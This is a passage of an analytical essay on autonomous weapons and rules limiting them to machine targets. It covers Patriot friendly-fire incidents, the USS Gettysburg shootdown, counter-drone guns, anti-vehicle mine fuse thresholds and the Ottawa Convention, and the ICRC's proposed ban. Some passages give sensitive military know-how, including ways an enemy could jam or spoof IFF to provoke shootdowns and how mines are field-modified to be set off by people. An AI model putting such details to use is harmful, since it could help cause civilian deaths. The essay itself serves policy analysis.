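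IFF failed on both the battery and the aircraft. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the inquiry found no firm evidence that it had responded to a query at any point in the mission. It had passed a check by ground staff before the engines started. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, but some power failures may produce no warning in the cockpit. The crew could have followed the procedure for aircraft with failed IFF only if they had known about the failure.

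The inquiry counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. This seems slightly inconsistent with its account of the transponder, since a unit without power would presumably not have answered in Mode 1 either. An encrypted Mode 4 answer, however, would have prevented the shot.

The inquiry also listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning here that the battery was working alone. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Another factor was the planned route for returning aircraft, which took no account of where the Patriots were.

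US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the error more to the aircraft. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official American news release, Central Command officials said that the transponder failure caused the misidentification, and the investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures. Both accounts fit the facts, but the British one is more useful to designers of such systems, because transponders will sometimes fail and designers have to decide what the weapon does when that happens.

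### The Hornet

According to Hawley, after the Tornado's loss commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was meant to give people a chance to check before firing.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 Hornets were flying south after a mission over Iraq. Patriot missiles destroyed one near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that he had named American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last email home.

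Investigators and analysts agree that Patriot operators believed they were facing an Iraqi ballistic missile. They disagree about how the error arose:

- CNA (2018), a US research organisation that studies military operations, holds that Patriot tracked the Hornet itself and misclassified it as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area the battery was defending. An E-3 radar aircraft had already reported the Hornets as friendly, but Patriot held them as unknown and did not link its own tracks to the E-3's.
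- Hawley holds that the missile on the screen did not exist. Electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. A Patriot interceptor went to look for the missile, switched on its own seeker near the expected position, and found the Hornet instead.
- The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary. One battery took the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery did too, and their agreement made everyone "increasingly confident". The summary did not explain what had fooled them.

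A CBS report quoted in the AI Incident Database gives Hawley's version some support. It described Patriot operators seeing spurious tracks labelled as incoming ballistic missiles. The two versions would call for different repairs. If CNA is right, better classification or a link to the E-3's data might have saved White. If Hawley is right, the software never targeted the Hornet, and the interceptor's seeker selected it after launch. The agreement between batteries would also be weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same source of interference might have affected both radars.

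The state of the Hornet's transponder is less clear than that of the Tornado's. But the E-3's report means that some part of the network had correct information about the jet before the launch.

The second look failed when the officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted the launchers prepared, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. The first launcher fired as soon as it was ready, which CNA says took a few seconds. CNA also says the operator had not examined the track before giving the order. In the Post's account, the command centre explicitly ordered the launch. If that is right, the deaths on 2 April and 22 March would be more alike, since in both cases people approved a shot because the machine had misidentified the target.

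An Army board recommended an official reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually decided against any disciplinary action.

### One mistake in 20,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They definitely hit eight and probably hit the ninth. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

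Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in every 20,000. But they fired at eleven targets in total, nine missiles and the two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were mistakes. Mistakes were rare per sortie but made up a large share of engagements because friendly aircraft were far more common than missiles.

The error rate per sortie makes the systems look safer than they were, since many of those aircraft presumably never came near a battery. Even so, errors this rare are hard to find in ordinary testing. If mistakes occur independently, once in 20,000 flights on average, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights has a 95% chance of producing none.

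The board identified three main shortfalls. The first was Mode 4 IFF, which had "performed very poorly". It had done so in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. The second was that Patriot, the E-3s and the Navy's Aegis ships didn't share their data well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone". The third was Patriot's way of operating, which was designed for heavy missile attacks. The procedure was largely automatic and operators trusted the software, but in Iraq nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

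It recommended fixing Mode 4, improving the shared picture of the airspace, and giving operators more oversight and control of major actions, with new software, displays and training to support this. It also recommended protective measures such as safe return corridors, which are routes where friendly aircraft can fly home without being shot at. A corridor works even when an aircraft's transponder doesn't, but an enemy who learns the route could send a missile down it.

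### Would more human control have saved them?

Hawley doubts that putting an operator in charge of an automatic system gives much control. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The operator must stay alert through the boredom and then, in that minute, know enough about the surrounding airspace to overrule a computer that is usually right. Hawley thinks people are very bad at this. In his view, a highly automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be.

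The Army began teaching crews that the software can be wrong and how to question its classifications, and it added checks before firing. But Hawley reports that the Army did not substantially lengthen the training.

In 2003 the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, tried to protect pilots by forbidding the batteries to fire, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get that approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop. If it had, soldiers on the ground could have died because of the rule.

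CNA argues that the debate focuses too much on the decision to fire. People could have prevented the Hornet's loss much earlier, for example by setting up return corridors or getting the E-3's information to the Patriot crews. CNA's report also gives examples of people who had a good deal of control and made terrible mistakes. At Nasiriyah in March 2003, a controller wrongly told US pilots in A-10 attack aircraft that no friendly forces were there, and they made at least eight attacks on what they took for enemy pickup trucks. US fire killed at least ten Marines.

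This is a good argument against treating human approval as a solution, but a weaker one for automation. The Marines and the airmen died from the same cause, wrong information about who was where, and automation can act on wrong information faster.

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one F/A-18 and fired at another as they were coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ship's crew had mistaken the first for a cruise missile launched by the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen. The two airmen in that jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected, and rescuers picked them up. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

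TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the Navy's findings. The Gettysburg uses Aegis, but in this case the captain decided to fire. He had bad information, partly because of equipment failures. The ship's IFF system had been failing intermittently in several ways, and the sailors on duty didn't know it wasn't working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. The crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land. Navy officers told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct Aegis deficiencies.

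The investigators still blamed the captain, concluding that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him and that he could have understood and mitigated the equipment problems. Calls to cease fire also went unheard or ignored, and the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

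The Navy had a human decide whether to fire, as many people want for autonomous weapons, and still came close to killing four airmen. The Defense Science Board had asked for both more operator control and better identification, and the Gettysburg shootdown suggests that operator control does little good without better identification. The shootdown came almost twenty years after the board's report, which also suggests that IFF is hard to fix.

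### People inside a permitted target

Patriot harmed three people in 2003, even though its targets were materiel. In the terms of the three prohibitions set out earlier, it did not aim at people, and no person's body triggered it.

Although Patriot can target crewed aircraft, it had no assigned role against them during the invasion. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles, neither of which carries a crew. This was about as close as a real weapon gets to Canning's ideal of shooting the arrow and sparing the archer. The airmen died because the software classified crewed aircraft, or a false target that led to one, as uncrewed missiles.

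People can therefore die under a machines-only rule in two ways. If the list of permitted targets includes crewed machines, such as fighter jets, the weapon can be expected to kill people when it works properly, as with Canning's submarines. If the list contains only uncrewed machines, people would die only if the weapon misclassified a target. Restricting the list to uncrewed machines is still worth doing, because any deaths would then result from errors that engineers can try to reduce.

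A person detector would be little help, because no camera on the ground can reliably find a pilot behind a canopy several miles away at night. The practical choices are to identify the kind of aircraft more reliably or to require the weapon to hold fire when the identification is uncertain. If the track is a missile heading for a barracks, however, holding fire could leave the people there to be killed.

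CNA suggests introducing lethal autonomy in easier settings first. It includes air defence among them because civilians there are rare or easy to identify, though it accepts that the risk to friendly forces remains. But crews have confused airliners with missiles, even though the two differ far more than a combatant and a farmer do. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines three airliners destroyed by air defence missiles: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. It treats them as cases about the human operator's role, so they are stronger evidence against the idea that air defence is easy than against automation. They also show that a single error can kill hundreds of people, because an aircraft the weapon is permitted to attack may be carrying them.

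An enemy could try to cause such errors. Jamming IFF would leave every friendly aircraft in the area unidentified, as the Tornado was, and crews would have to choose between holding fire and risking their own pilots, either of which helps the enemy. He could also imitate a friendly reply to get a missile through, which is a good reason to encrypt the codes and to worry about relying on Mode 1. A provocateur would most want the defender to shoot down an airliner, and might time a missile attack for when one is crossing the same airspace, so that the defender fires on it in haste.

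### Guns and interceptors against drones

Small drones seem to avoid the hardest part of the problem because nobody is aboard them. A weapon that fires at them can still endanger people underneath and people in other aircraft, such as a low-flying helicopter, that the software might mistake for a drone.

The second group matters more than it did for Patriot, because small drones often fly low. Suppose an automatic gun defends a base against a drone approaching at a height of 50 metres. When the drone is 1,000 metres away, the barrel points less than three degrees above the horizontal, and bullets that miss continue over whatever lies beyond. A machines-only rule does not address this danger, which comes from the line of fire even when the gun has selected the right target.

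The owner could bar the gun from firing below five degrees. Ignoring bullet drop, the gun would then have to wait until the same drone was about 570 metres away. If the drone flew at 20 metres a second, the crew would lose about 21 seconds of shooting. These figures are invented, but any limit of this kind gains safety by shortening the firing time. Some danger remains, because the bullets or their fragments must land somewhere.

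Blocking directions of fire has a large advantage over a person detector because it depends only on measuring where the barrel is pointing, which the gun can do well. A base commander could block the directions of a village and a road and be fairly confident that the gun won't fire towards them. But the block doesn't protect people outside those sectors, including anyone who has left one. An enemy who learns which sectors are blocked would fly his drones through them.

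Ramming a target with an interceptor drone avoids most of the stray bullets, but two wrecks may fall instead of one, perhaps with an unexploded warhead. If the drone's own seeker selects the target in the final seconds, the drone could also repeat the error in Hawley's account of the Hornet by homing in on a different object from the one it was launched at.

How carefully an armed force considers these dangers depends partly on what it counts as a failure. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a Pentagon memorandum dated 5 November 2026 instructs senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction". They must report each case to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's defences against drones. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not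 delay protection.

He has a reasonable case, because drones do threaten bases and a slow approval can get people killed. But an official who refuses to let a gun fire across a road now has to report the risk created by his refusal, and he has no way to record an accident it may have prevented.

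## Anti-vehicle mines and the attempt to exclude people by weight

The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, and an anti-vehicle mine implements a machines-only rule in about the simplest form possible. An anti-tank mine can distinguish tanks from soldiers by weight, using a lid and a metal pin, and armies have relied on such devices for about a century. It has no sensor for detecting people, so it explodes under anything heavy enough, and its designers count on people being too light to set it off.

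### A threshold in kilograms

Engineers began designing these fuses after tanks appeared in large numbers in 1917. According to von Tresckow's *Land Mines* (1978), a history that the US Navy translated from German, they wanted a charge that would explode under a tank track but not under "a soldier running across it". One design put a metal pin through the striker, the spring-loaded part that sets off the explosive. Only a heavy load sheared the pin and released the spring. Other designs held the striker back with levers or steel balls.

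The load on the lid is the sensor reading, and the strength of the pin sets the threshold. Manufacturers state the threshold in kilograms, by which they mean the force an object of that mass exerts at rest. A 150 kg threshold is a force of about 1,470 newtons.

Ideally the threshold would be far above the force of any person and far below that of any military vehicle. Many mines don't come close to this. In *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002), the campaign group Human Rights Watch collected thresholds from reference books and military databases, including these:

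| Mine and origin | Load that sets off the pressure fuse | Easier way to set it off |
|---|---|---|
| AE T1, Brazil | 60–140 kg | None listed |
| TMA-1, former Yugoslavia | 100 kg | None listed |
| TM-57, former Soviet Union | 120–400 kg | Push a tilt rod with 21 kg |
| M-15, United States | 158–338 kg | Push a tilt rod with 1.7 kg |
| P2 Mk 2, Pakistan | 180–300 kg | Remove the pressure plate, then press with 10 kg |
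| Type 72, China | 300–800 kg | None listed |

A single mine can have several thresholds. Von Tresckow reports that the German T-Mi 35 of the Second World War took 190 kg to set off at the centre of its lid but only 100 kg at the edge. An Italian mine of the same war took about 60 kg, which is less than many soldiers weigh.

Designers can't raise the threshold until everyone is safe, because the mine would then fail to detonate under vehicles they want to hit. The first two British models proved too insensitive. The Geneva centre that supports mine clearance lists trucks and lighter vehicles as targets, as well as tanks (GICHD, 2016). A car weighing 1,200 kg puts about 300 kg on each wheel, so a threshold of 500 kg would protect nearly everyone on foot but would also let light military vehicles pass.

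Governments have tried to agree on the minimum weight that should set off an anti-vehicle mine. Experts convened by the ICRC in 2001 recommended 150 kg. Germany's *Sensitive Fuses for Anti Vehicle Mines* (2002) put the "limit for personnel risk" at 90 kg in its example and doubled it to reach a recommended threshold of 180 kg. Ninety kilograms is a reasonable figure for a man standing still, but the early designers had worried about a man running, who presses down with more force.

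### A person running

A runner presses on the ground with more than his own weight because each step has to stop his fall and push him up again. Suppose he weighs 80 kg and his peak force is 2.5 times his body weight:

80 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 2.5 = 1,960 newtons

A resting load of 200 kg exerts the same force. The runner exceeds both the 150 kg minimum and Germany's 180 kg.

The multiple of 2.5 is realistic. In *Ground Reaction Forces During Physical Training in Military Recruits*, Collins, Jones and Llewellyn had eight barefoot volunteers run across a force-measuring plate for a British defence research centre. The peak averaged 26.97 newtons per kilogram of body mass, or 2.75 times body weight. Two other papers together give a similar figure. *A Review of Piezoelectric Footwear Energy Harvesters* puts walking at 1.1 to 1.3 times body weight, and *Lower limb joint loading during high-impact activities*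 found peaks up to 105% higher in running than in walking. A 105% increase would give about 2.3 to 2.7 times body weight for running.

If running multiplies the force of a person's weight by 2.5, anyone over 60 kg exceeds the 150 kg threshold while running, and anyone over 72 kg exceeds 180 kg. At the average multiple Collins and colleagues measured for walking, an 80 kg person presses with the equivalent of about 101 kg, slightly more than the TMA-1's listed threshold. If he carries a 40 kg pack and the multiple stays the same, he presses with about 152 kg. The force measured in the same experiment for landing from an 85-centimetre drop would equal a resting load of nearly 450 kg for an 80 kg person.

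These sums compare peak forces, but a fuse may need the force to last longer than a brief peak. The volunteers' feet reached their first impact peak after 26 milliseconds, which may be too short to move a stiff or damped mechanism far enough. A foot also covers only part of a large lid, and the experts of 2001 suggested fuses that respond only to pressure over a "significant area". On a lid like the T-Mi 35's, however, a foot near the edge would need less force to set off the mine. Soil over a buried mine also cushions and spreads the load, whereas the volunteers ran on a rigid plate.

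The calculation shows that 150 kg is not a safe upper limit for the force a person can exert on a mine, though it can't predict whether a particular mine will explode under a particular runner. Loughborough University and the campaign group Landmine Action had reached the same conclusion about the limit by 2001. Human Rights Watch reports that their research showed people running, skipping or getting down from a truck could exert far more than the equivalent of 150 kg.

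### Wires, rods and magnets

Other fuses on anti-vehicle mines don't measure weight. A tripwire sets off the mine when something pulls the wire. Germany, in a 2003 paper quoted in the ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2005), put the necessary pull at 1 to 4 kg and called the risk to individuals high. A breakwire sets off the mine when something snaps or crushes the wire. An infrared beam across a road can have much the same effect.

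A tilt rod stands up from the mine and sets it off when a passing vehicle pushes the rod sideways. The M-15's rod needs 1.7 kg of force, about one ninetieth of the lowest load listed for its pressure fuse. A person walking through long grass could easily push that hard. Germany concluded that engineers could not design a tilt rod or breakwire that a person would not, within reason, set off.

People are less likely to set off magnetic fuses, which respond to metal or to changes in the magnetic field around the mine, because a person carries much less metal than a truck. But experts warned that small amounts of metal could in theory set them off, particularly early designs. Moving or turning the mine also changes the field it senses, so someone who picks it up may set it off. Human Rights Watch mentions suspicions that the Swedish FFV-028 could explode when somebody sweeps a mine detector over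 it.

Designers can also combine sensors. In some designs that the experts discussed in 2001, a vehicle crushes a fibre-optic cable, which activates other sensors that can supposedly tell vehicles from people. France was then studying a replacement of this kind for the breakwire on one of its mines. The idea is sound, because a runner may produce the same reading as a truck on one sensor but is unlikely to do so on several. A search found no public account of how often such sensors err in mines now in service, so it is hard to judge whether they have solved the problem.

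The soldiers who lay a mine can undo its maker's attempt to exclude people in a few minutes. Many mines and fuses share the same screw threads, so a unit can remove one fuse and fit another. Human Rights Watch (2005) summarized this on a slide as "Design occurs in the field". One Yugoslav tilt rod has a hole for attaching a tripwire. Clearance teams have also reported finding anti-vehicle mines without their pressure plates. Removing the plate from the Pakistani P2 lowers the load needed to set it off from at least 180 kg to about 10 kg.

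### Why armies protect mines from people

Excluding people makes a mine easier for the enemy to remove. If it explodes only under vehicles, a soldier can walk up to it, dig it out and perhaps use it himself. In the Second World War, armies therefore protected their anti-tank mines by laying anti-personnel mines among them, as von Tresckow describes.

An anti-handling device makes a mine explode when someone tampers with it. One kind works like a mousetrap, with the mine's weight holding down a hinged striker. Some models release the striker when as little as 2.25 kg of pressure is removed. Another kind contains a ball bearing in a metal cage, and when the mine moves, the ball completes an electrical circuit.

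The person who disturbs the mine might be an enemy engineer or a boy collecting scrap metal, and a spring or ball bearing cannot detect that person's intention. The experts of 2001 had trouble naming any physical difference between deliberate tampering and an innocent disturbance, and they did not agree on a design standard.

### What the convention says

The 1997 Mine Ban Convention, also called the Ottawa Convention, prohibits its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. It defines an anti-personnel mine as one that is "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and will incapacitate, injure or kill people. The ICRC has adapted this wording for its proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

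Under the definition, a mine designed to be set off by a vehicle "as opposed to a person" does not count as an anti-personnel mine just because it has an anti-handling device. A member state may therefore keep an anti-tank mine that kills an engineer who tries to lift it.

The negotiators in Oslo limited this exception by adding the word "intentionally", according to *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices*, a Human Rights Watch fact sheet. Britain wanted the definition to cover devices that react when someone tampers with "or otherwise" disturbs the mine. Norway proposed adding "intentionally" before "disturb", so that a mine that explodes after an innocent act would still count as an anti-personnel mine, and Britain agreed the next day. The negotiators also rejected an American proposal to exempt systems that pack anti-personnel and anti-tank mines in a single canister.

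Several governments later tried to show that their devices reacted only to deliberate interference. France argued that nobody could remove its buried HPD F2 mine by accident. Austria held that an unintentional act could not disturb its Pz 88 enough to set it off. The French argument works for a person with a spade who knows that the mine is there, but it is less convincing for a farmer whose plough turns it up.

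### Whether "designed to" means "able to"

The exception covers only the anti-handling device. It leaves open whether the convention bans a mine intended for vehicles if its main fuse is so sensitive that a person can set it off. According to the ICRC's survey, most of the states that had taken a position by 2005 thought it bans such mines.

| Position | States and organisations |
|---|---|
| The convention bans the mine if a person can easily or unintentionally set it off | Australia, Canada, Kenya, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, the ICRC, Human Rights Watch |
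| The purpose of the design decides, and an unintended effect is not enough | Britain, the Czech Republic, Denmark, France |
| Technical standards, under a different treaty, are a better way to deal with such fuses | Germany, Japan, Sweden |

Norway relied on the drafting history. An earlier treaty, Amended Protocol II to the CCW, defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily" designed to explode because of a person, and the Oslo negotiators deliberately left that word out. Norway took this to mean that a mine's main purpose doesn't matter. Human Rights Watch adds that Australia asked the Oslo conference to recognise a consensus that the convention prohibits anti-vehicle mines that function as anti-personnel mines, and that no delegation objected. This account comes from Stephen Goose, an advocate who attended as a deputy leader of the campaigners' delegation.

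Britain agreed that the convention's definition was broader than the earlier one. It accepted that a mine was illegal if "any part of the design purpose" was for a person to set it off, but it denied that "designed to" meant "capable of". It argued that this reading might ban every mine that a person could set off in some rare circumstance. France objected that classifying a weapon by its effects contradicted the law of armed conflict. But its defence minister had written that the convention would be meaningless if states could keep real anti-personnel mines under another name.

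The ICRC answered that if a person can easily set off a mine, that is a result of its design, whatever the maker intended and however the mine is labelled. It also pointed out that the opposing view would have an absurd consequence, because the convention would forbid killing someone with a small mine but allow killing him in the same way with a much larger one.

The ICRC has the better argument about tripwires and tilt rods. Someone who chooses a fuse that a 1.7 kg push will set off knows that a passing person can trigger it. Britain called tripwires, breakwires and tilt rods unacceptable on anti-tank mines, so in practice it disagreed with the ICRC less than its legal position suggests.

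Pressure fuses are harder to write a rule for. If a running person can press on a fuse with more than 150 kg, a ban on any mine that a person *could* set off would cover a large share of the pressure mines in the table above, and Britain's worry becomes realistic. The word "easily" in the ICRC's position avoids this, but someone then has to decide what counts as easily. Zambia did so in a 2003 law, which treats a mine as anti-personnel if a weight below 150 kg can set it off. Canada told the 2001 experts that it favoured the same minimum. A number is easier to enforce than an argument about purpose, though many runners could still set off a mine that meets this one.

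The disagreement led Italy and Germany to classify the same weapons differently. Both had the MIFF, an aircraft-scattered mine with a magnetic fuse. Italy classified it as an anti-personnel mine and planned to destroy its stock, while Germany apparently decided that the convention allowed it. They also disagreed about the MUSPA, a munition with an acoustic fuse for keeping enemy airfields out of use.

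Some states got rid of fuses that might be illegal without settling whether they were. Slovakia banned tripwires and tilt rods on its anti-vehicle mines and in 2004 was destroying nearly 9,000 tilt-rod mines. Sweden prohibited its soldiers from taking certain mines out of storage with the tripwires still attached.

No international standard followed. The members of the CCW negotiated over anti-vehicle mines from 2001 to 2006. During these talks, one paper in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts tried to get around the word "capable" by defining a sensitive fuse as one that a person is "highly likely" to set off. According to ICRC (2008) slides, Germany consulted 15 to 20 of the most interested states, and their common analysis of these fuses was not a contested part of the draft agreement. But the members could not reach consensus on the whole agreement (GICHD, 2012), so the technical work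 was not adopted either. In November 2025, Germany (2025) was still asking for more consultations, this time because people were increasingly using anti-vehicle mines as components of improvised bombs.

### Buses and carts

Even a perfect weight threshold would protect only people on foot. A loaded bus presses on a mine much harder than an army jeep does, and a mine that measures weight cannot distinguish civilian passengers from soldiers. Article 36's *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012) finds that humanitarian problems are worst where armies have used these mines on and around roads.

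Suppose a loaded two-wheeled cart weighs 400 kg and puts 200 kg on each wheel. The running man in the earlier calculation exerts the same load, so a threshold of 250 kg would spare both. The bus would still set off the mine, so someone has to protect its passengers by keeping mines off the road or buses away from the mines.

The available casualty figures don't show how many people anti-vehicle mines kill. Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025. That was 10% more than in 2024, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Civilians made up 84% of the casualties, and children made up half of those whose age group was known. The total covers every kind of mine and other explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells. Human Rights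 Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the total to new use and production of anti-personnel mines, but the total is not limited to casualties from those mines.

It is also a count of recorded cases, hence "at least", and may miss someone who dies on a remote track. A search found no current count for anti-vehicle mines alone. To settle the dispute about fuses, such a count would also have to separate victims in vehicles from victims whose own bodies set off the mine. Britain complained in 2003 that nobody had presented evidence of a significant humanitarian problem from sensitive fuses on anti-tank mines. It was fair to ask for evidence, but a lack of such records is weak evidence that the fuses are safe. Missing figures may also help explain the milder reaction to anti-tank mines that Canning noted.

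Anti-vehicle mines are still being used. *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Landmine Monitor, which cites visual evidence that US forces may have dropped them from the air in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. The United States does not belong to the convention. Even if it did, and the mines were classed as anti-vehicle, the safety of people in those areas would still depend on where the mines landed and what those people drove.

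### Leaving the convention

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the convention in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia. These were the first withdrawals in its history. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, with production possibly starting by the end of 2026, and Finland plans to begin making one million in 2028. Latvia and Lithuania also say they intend to develop or acquire such mines.

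Ukraine, which is still a member, announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend the operation" of the convention during its war with Russia. It has since made and used anti-personnel mines, including types that drones deliver. Human Rights Watch argues that the convention does not allow a suspension and that Ukraine remains fully bound, but this argument has had little practical effect in a war against an enemy that uses mines extensively.

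Other countries have joined the convention. Lebanon acceded on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict, and Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) gives 1 November as the date its membership took effect. The Marshall Islands and Tonga have also joined. The convention bound 162 countries in November 2026.

The five countries that left the treaty had always been free to use anti-vehicle mines, provided that these did not count as anti-personnel mines. They therefore left so that they could use weapons that work against people on foot. One long-standing use of such weapons is to stop enemy engineers from walking up to anti-tank mines and removing them.

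## The Red Cross clause banning weapons triggered by persons

The mine convention's test is whether a mine's designers meant a person to set it off, and the ICRC thinks a similar test can work for weapons with cameras and software. In August 2026 the ICRC asked the CCW's expert group to add two provisions to its draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would restrict the rest to targeting military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships.

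### What each phrase adds

The ban would make it illegal "in all circumstances to develop and use" the weapons it describes, so a commander couldn't defend himself by showing that everyone in the area was an enemy soldier or that an operator was watching the screen.

Because the clause includes the word *develop*, a state could break it without ever using such a weapon. But unlike the mine convention, the clause doesn't mention production, stockpiling or transfer, so a government could argue that it may buy finished weapons abroad and store them.

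The clause covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", nearly the same wording as the mine convention. This includes weapons with crude sensors. A gun wired to a motion detector is covered because a person's presence triggers it, even though the detector contains no description of a human being and a deer would also set it off.

A weapon is also covered if its target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". This includes software that looks for a body's outline, a uniform or a way of walking. The word *otherwise* suggests that indirect signs of a person count too. A missile that homes in on a mobile phone detects only a radio signal, but whoever launches it is presumably doing so because of who is carrying the phone. The ICRC's paper doesn't define *represents*, so a state could deny that a phone represents anyone.

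Under the phrase "designed or used", a weapon designed to be triggered by people is illegal from the start. A weapon designed to be triggered by trucks also becomes illegal if somebody uses it in a way that lets people trigger it, for example by lowering its heat threshold until a human body is warm enough. The mine convention has only the word "designed", which is partly why governments could argue for years about anti-tank mines with sensitive fuses.

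The words *designed* and *used* don't cover a weapon that a person triggers through a fault nobody expected, because nobody designed or used it to work that way. They are harder to apply when somebody knew that people might trigger the weapon and made or used it anyway. Adding a word such as "foreseeably" to the clause would settle many of these cases.

The ban also applies only to weapons that meet the draft's definition of LAWS. The definition requires a system that can identify, select and engage a target, which probably excludes mines triggered by a pressure plate. If it included mines, the clause would forbid the anti-personnel mines that Poland and Finland plan to make. The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS also left room to exclude certain types of system later.

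### Five weapons

A tank-seeking munition is the easiest of the five to judge. It searches for a tank's outline and hot engine, so its target profile represents a machine and no person triggers it. The ban allows it, even though the crew will probably die. If the munition hits a bonfire by mistake and kills the people nearby, its user may have broken the ordinary rules on precautions, but such an unforeseen error would not breach the ban.

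A counter-drone turret also passes, because it fires at small flying objects with nobody aboard. It still passes if stray bullets hit a villager, since the villager didn't trigger the gun. The turret may have more trouble with the limit to military objectives by nature. A purpose-built attack drone is military by nature, but armies and armed groups also fight with commercial quadcopters. Civilians fly the same models, so a quadcopter arguably becomes a military objective only through its use. A strict reading of the limit could therefore prevent the turret from firing at many of the drones it was built to stop.

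Whether the ban covers Canning's gun, which fires at the shape of a rifle, depends on the gun's design. If it would fire at a rifle leaning against a wall with nobody near, its owner can argue that it targets an object. But if the designers made it ignore unattended rifles to save ammunition, it fires only when a person is there, and the ban applies. Even a gun that shoots at unattended rifles probably breaks the ban in use, because nearly every rifle it finds on a battlefield will be in someone's hands, and its owner knows this. Limiting targets to military objectives by nature doesn't settle the matter, because the ICRC counts enemy weapons as military by nature, which would include a soldier's rifle but not a farmer's.

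A face-matching drone might fall outside the draft's definition of LAWS, even though it seems to be exactly what the ICRC wants to forbid, since its target profile is a picture of a person. The definition excludes a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined "the specific target or specific group of targets". A commander who loads one man's photograph and orders the drone to kill him has arguably determined the specific target. The ICRC's own definition has a similar gap, because it leaves out weapons whose only autonomy lies in functions such as navigation or locking on to a predefined target.

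On 4 September the expert group's chair explained, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that a "specific group" is one the personnel have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system chooses among its members, it still counts as a LAWS. A drone that attacks anyone in a certain uniform therefore falls under the ban. A commander who loads 500 photographs into a system could say that he chose every member of the group. The best answer is that he chose 500 names and left the software to decide which person in the street has which name. The definition should make clear that this matching counts as selecting a target, because otherwise a ban on attacking people could permit a weapon that uses facial recognition to target them.

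The heat-seeking weapon set for engines raises the old argument about mines again. A resting person gives off roughly 100 watts of heat, so fifty people standing close together give off about 5 kilowatts, not far below an idling car. A coarse sensor that adds up the heat from a patch of ground might confuse them. Whether the weapon breaks the ban depends on what its maker and user knew:

| Situation | Existing law | Proposed ban |
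|---|---|---|
| Careful tests gave no sign that a crowd could trigger it | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |
| The commander knew, and expected crowds of civilians in the area | Indiscriminate attack | Probably a breach through use |
| The commander knew, and only able-bodied enemy soldiers were in the area | Can be lawful | Probably a breach through use |
| The maker knew from tests and left the sensor as it was | Depends on where users can safely deploy it | Disputed: was it "designed" this way? |

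A commander can't protect himself by avoiding the tests. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing what besides enemy vehicles could trigger it. The maker's case is harder because it again raises the dispute between the ICRC and Britain over whether a mine that people can easily set off is "designed" for them to do so.

The ban should not be read as containing a capability test, even though the draft defines LAWS by what a system "is capable of". Almost any sensor can mistake a person for something else in some rare circumstance, so under that test the ban would cover nearly every autonomous weapon, including the tank-seeking munition.

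### Why the ICRC wants people left out

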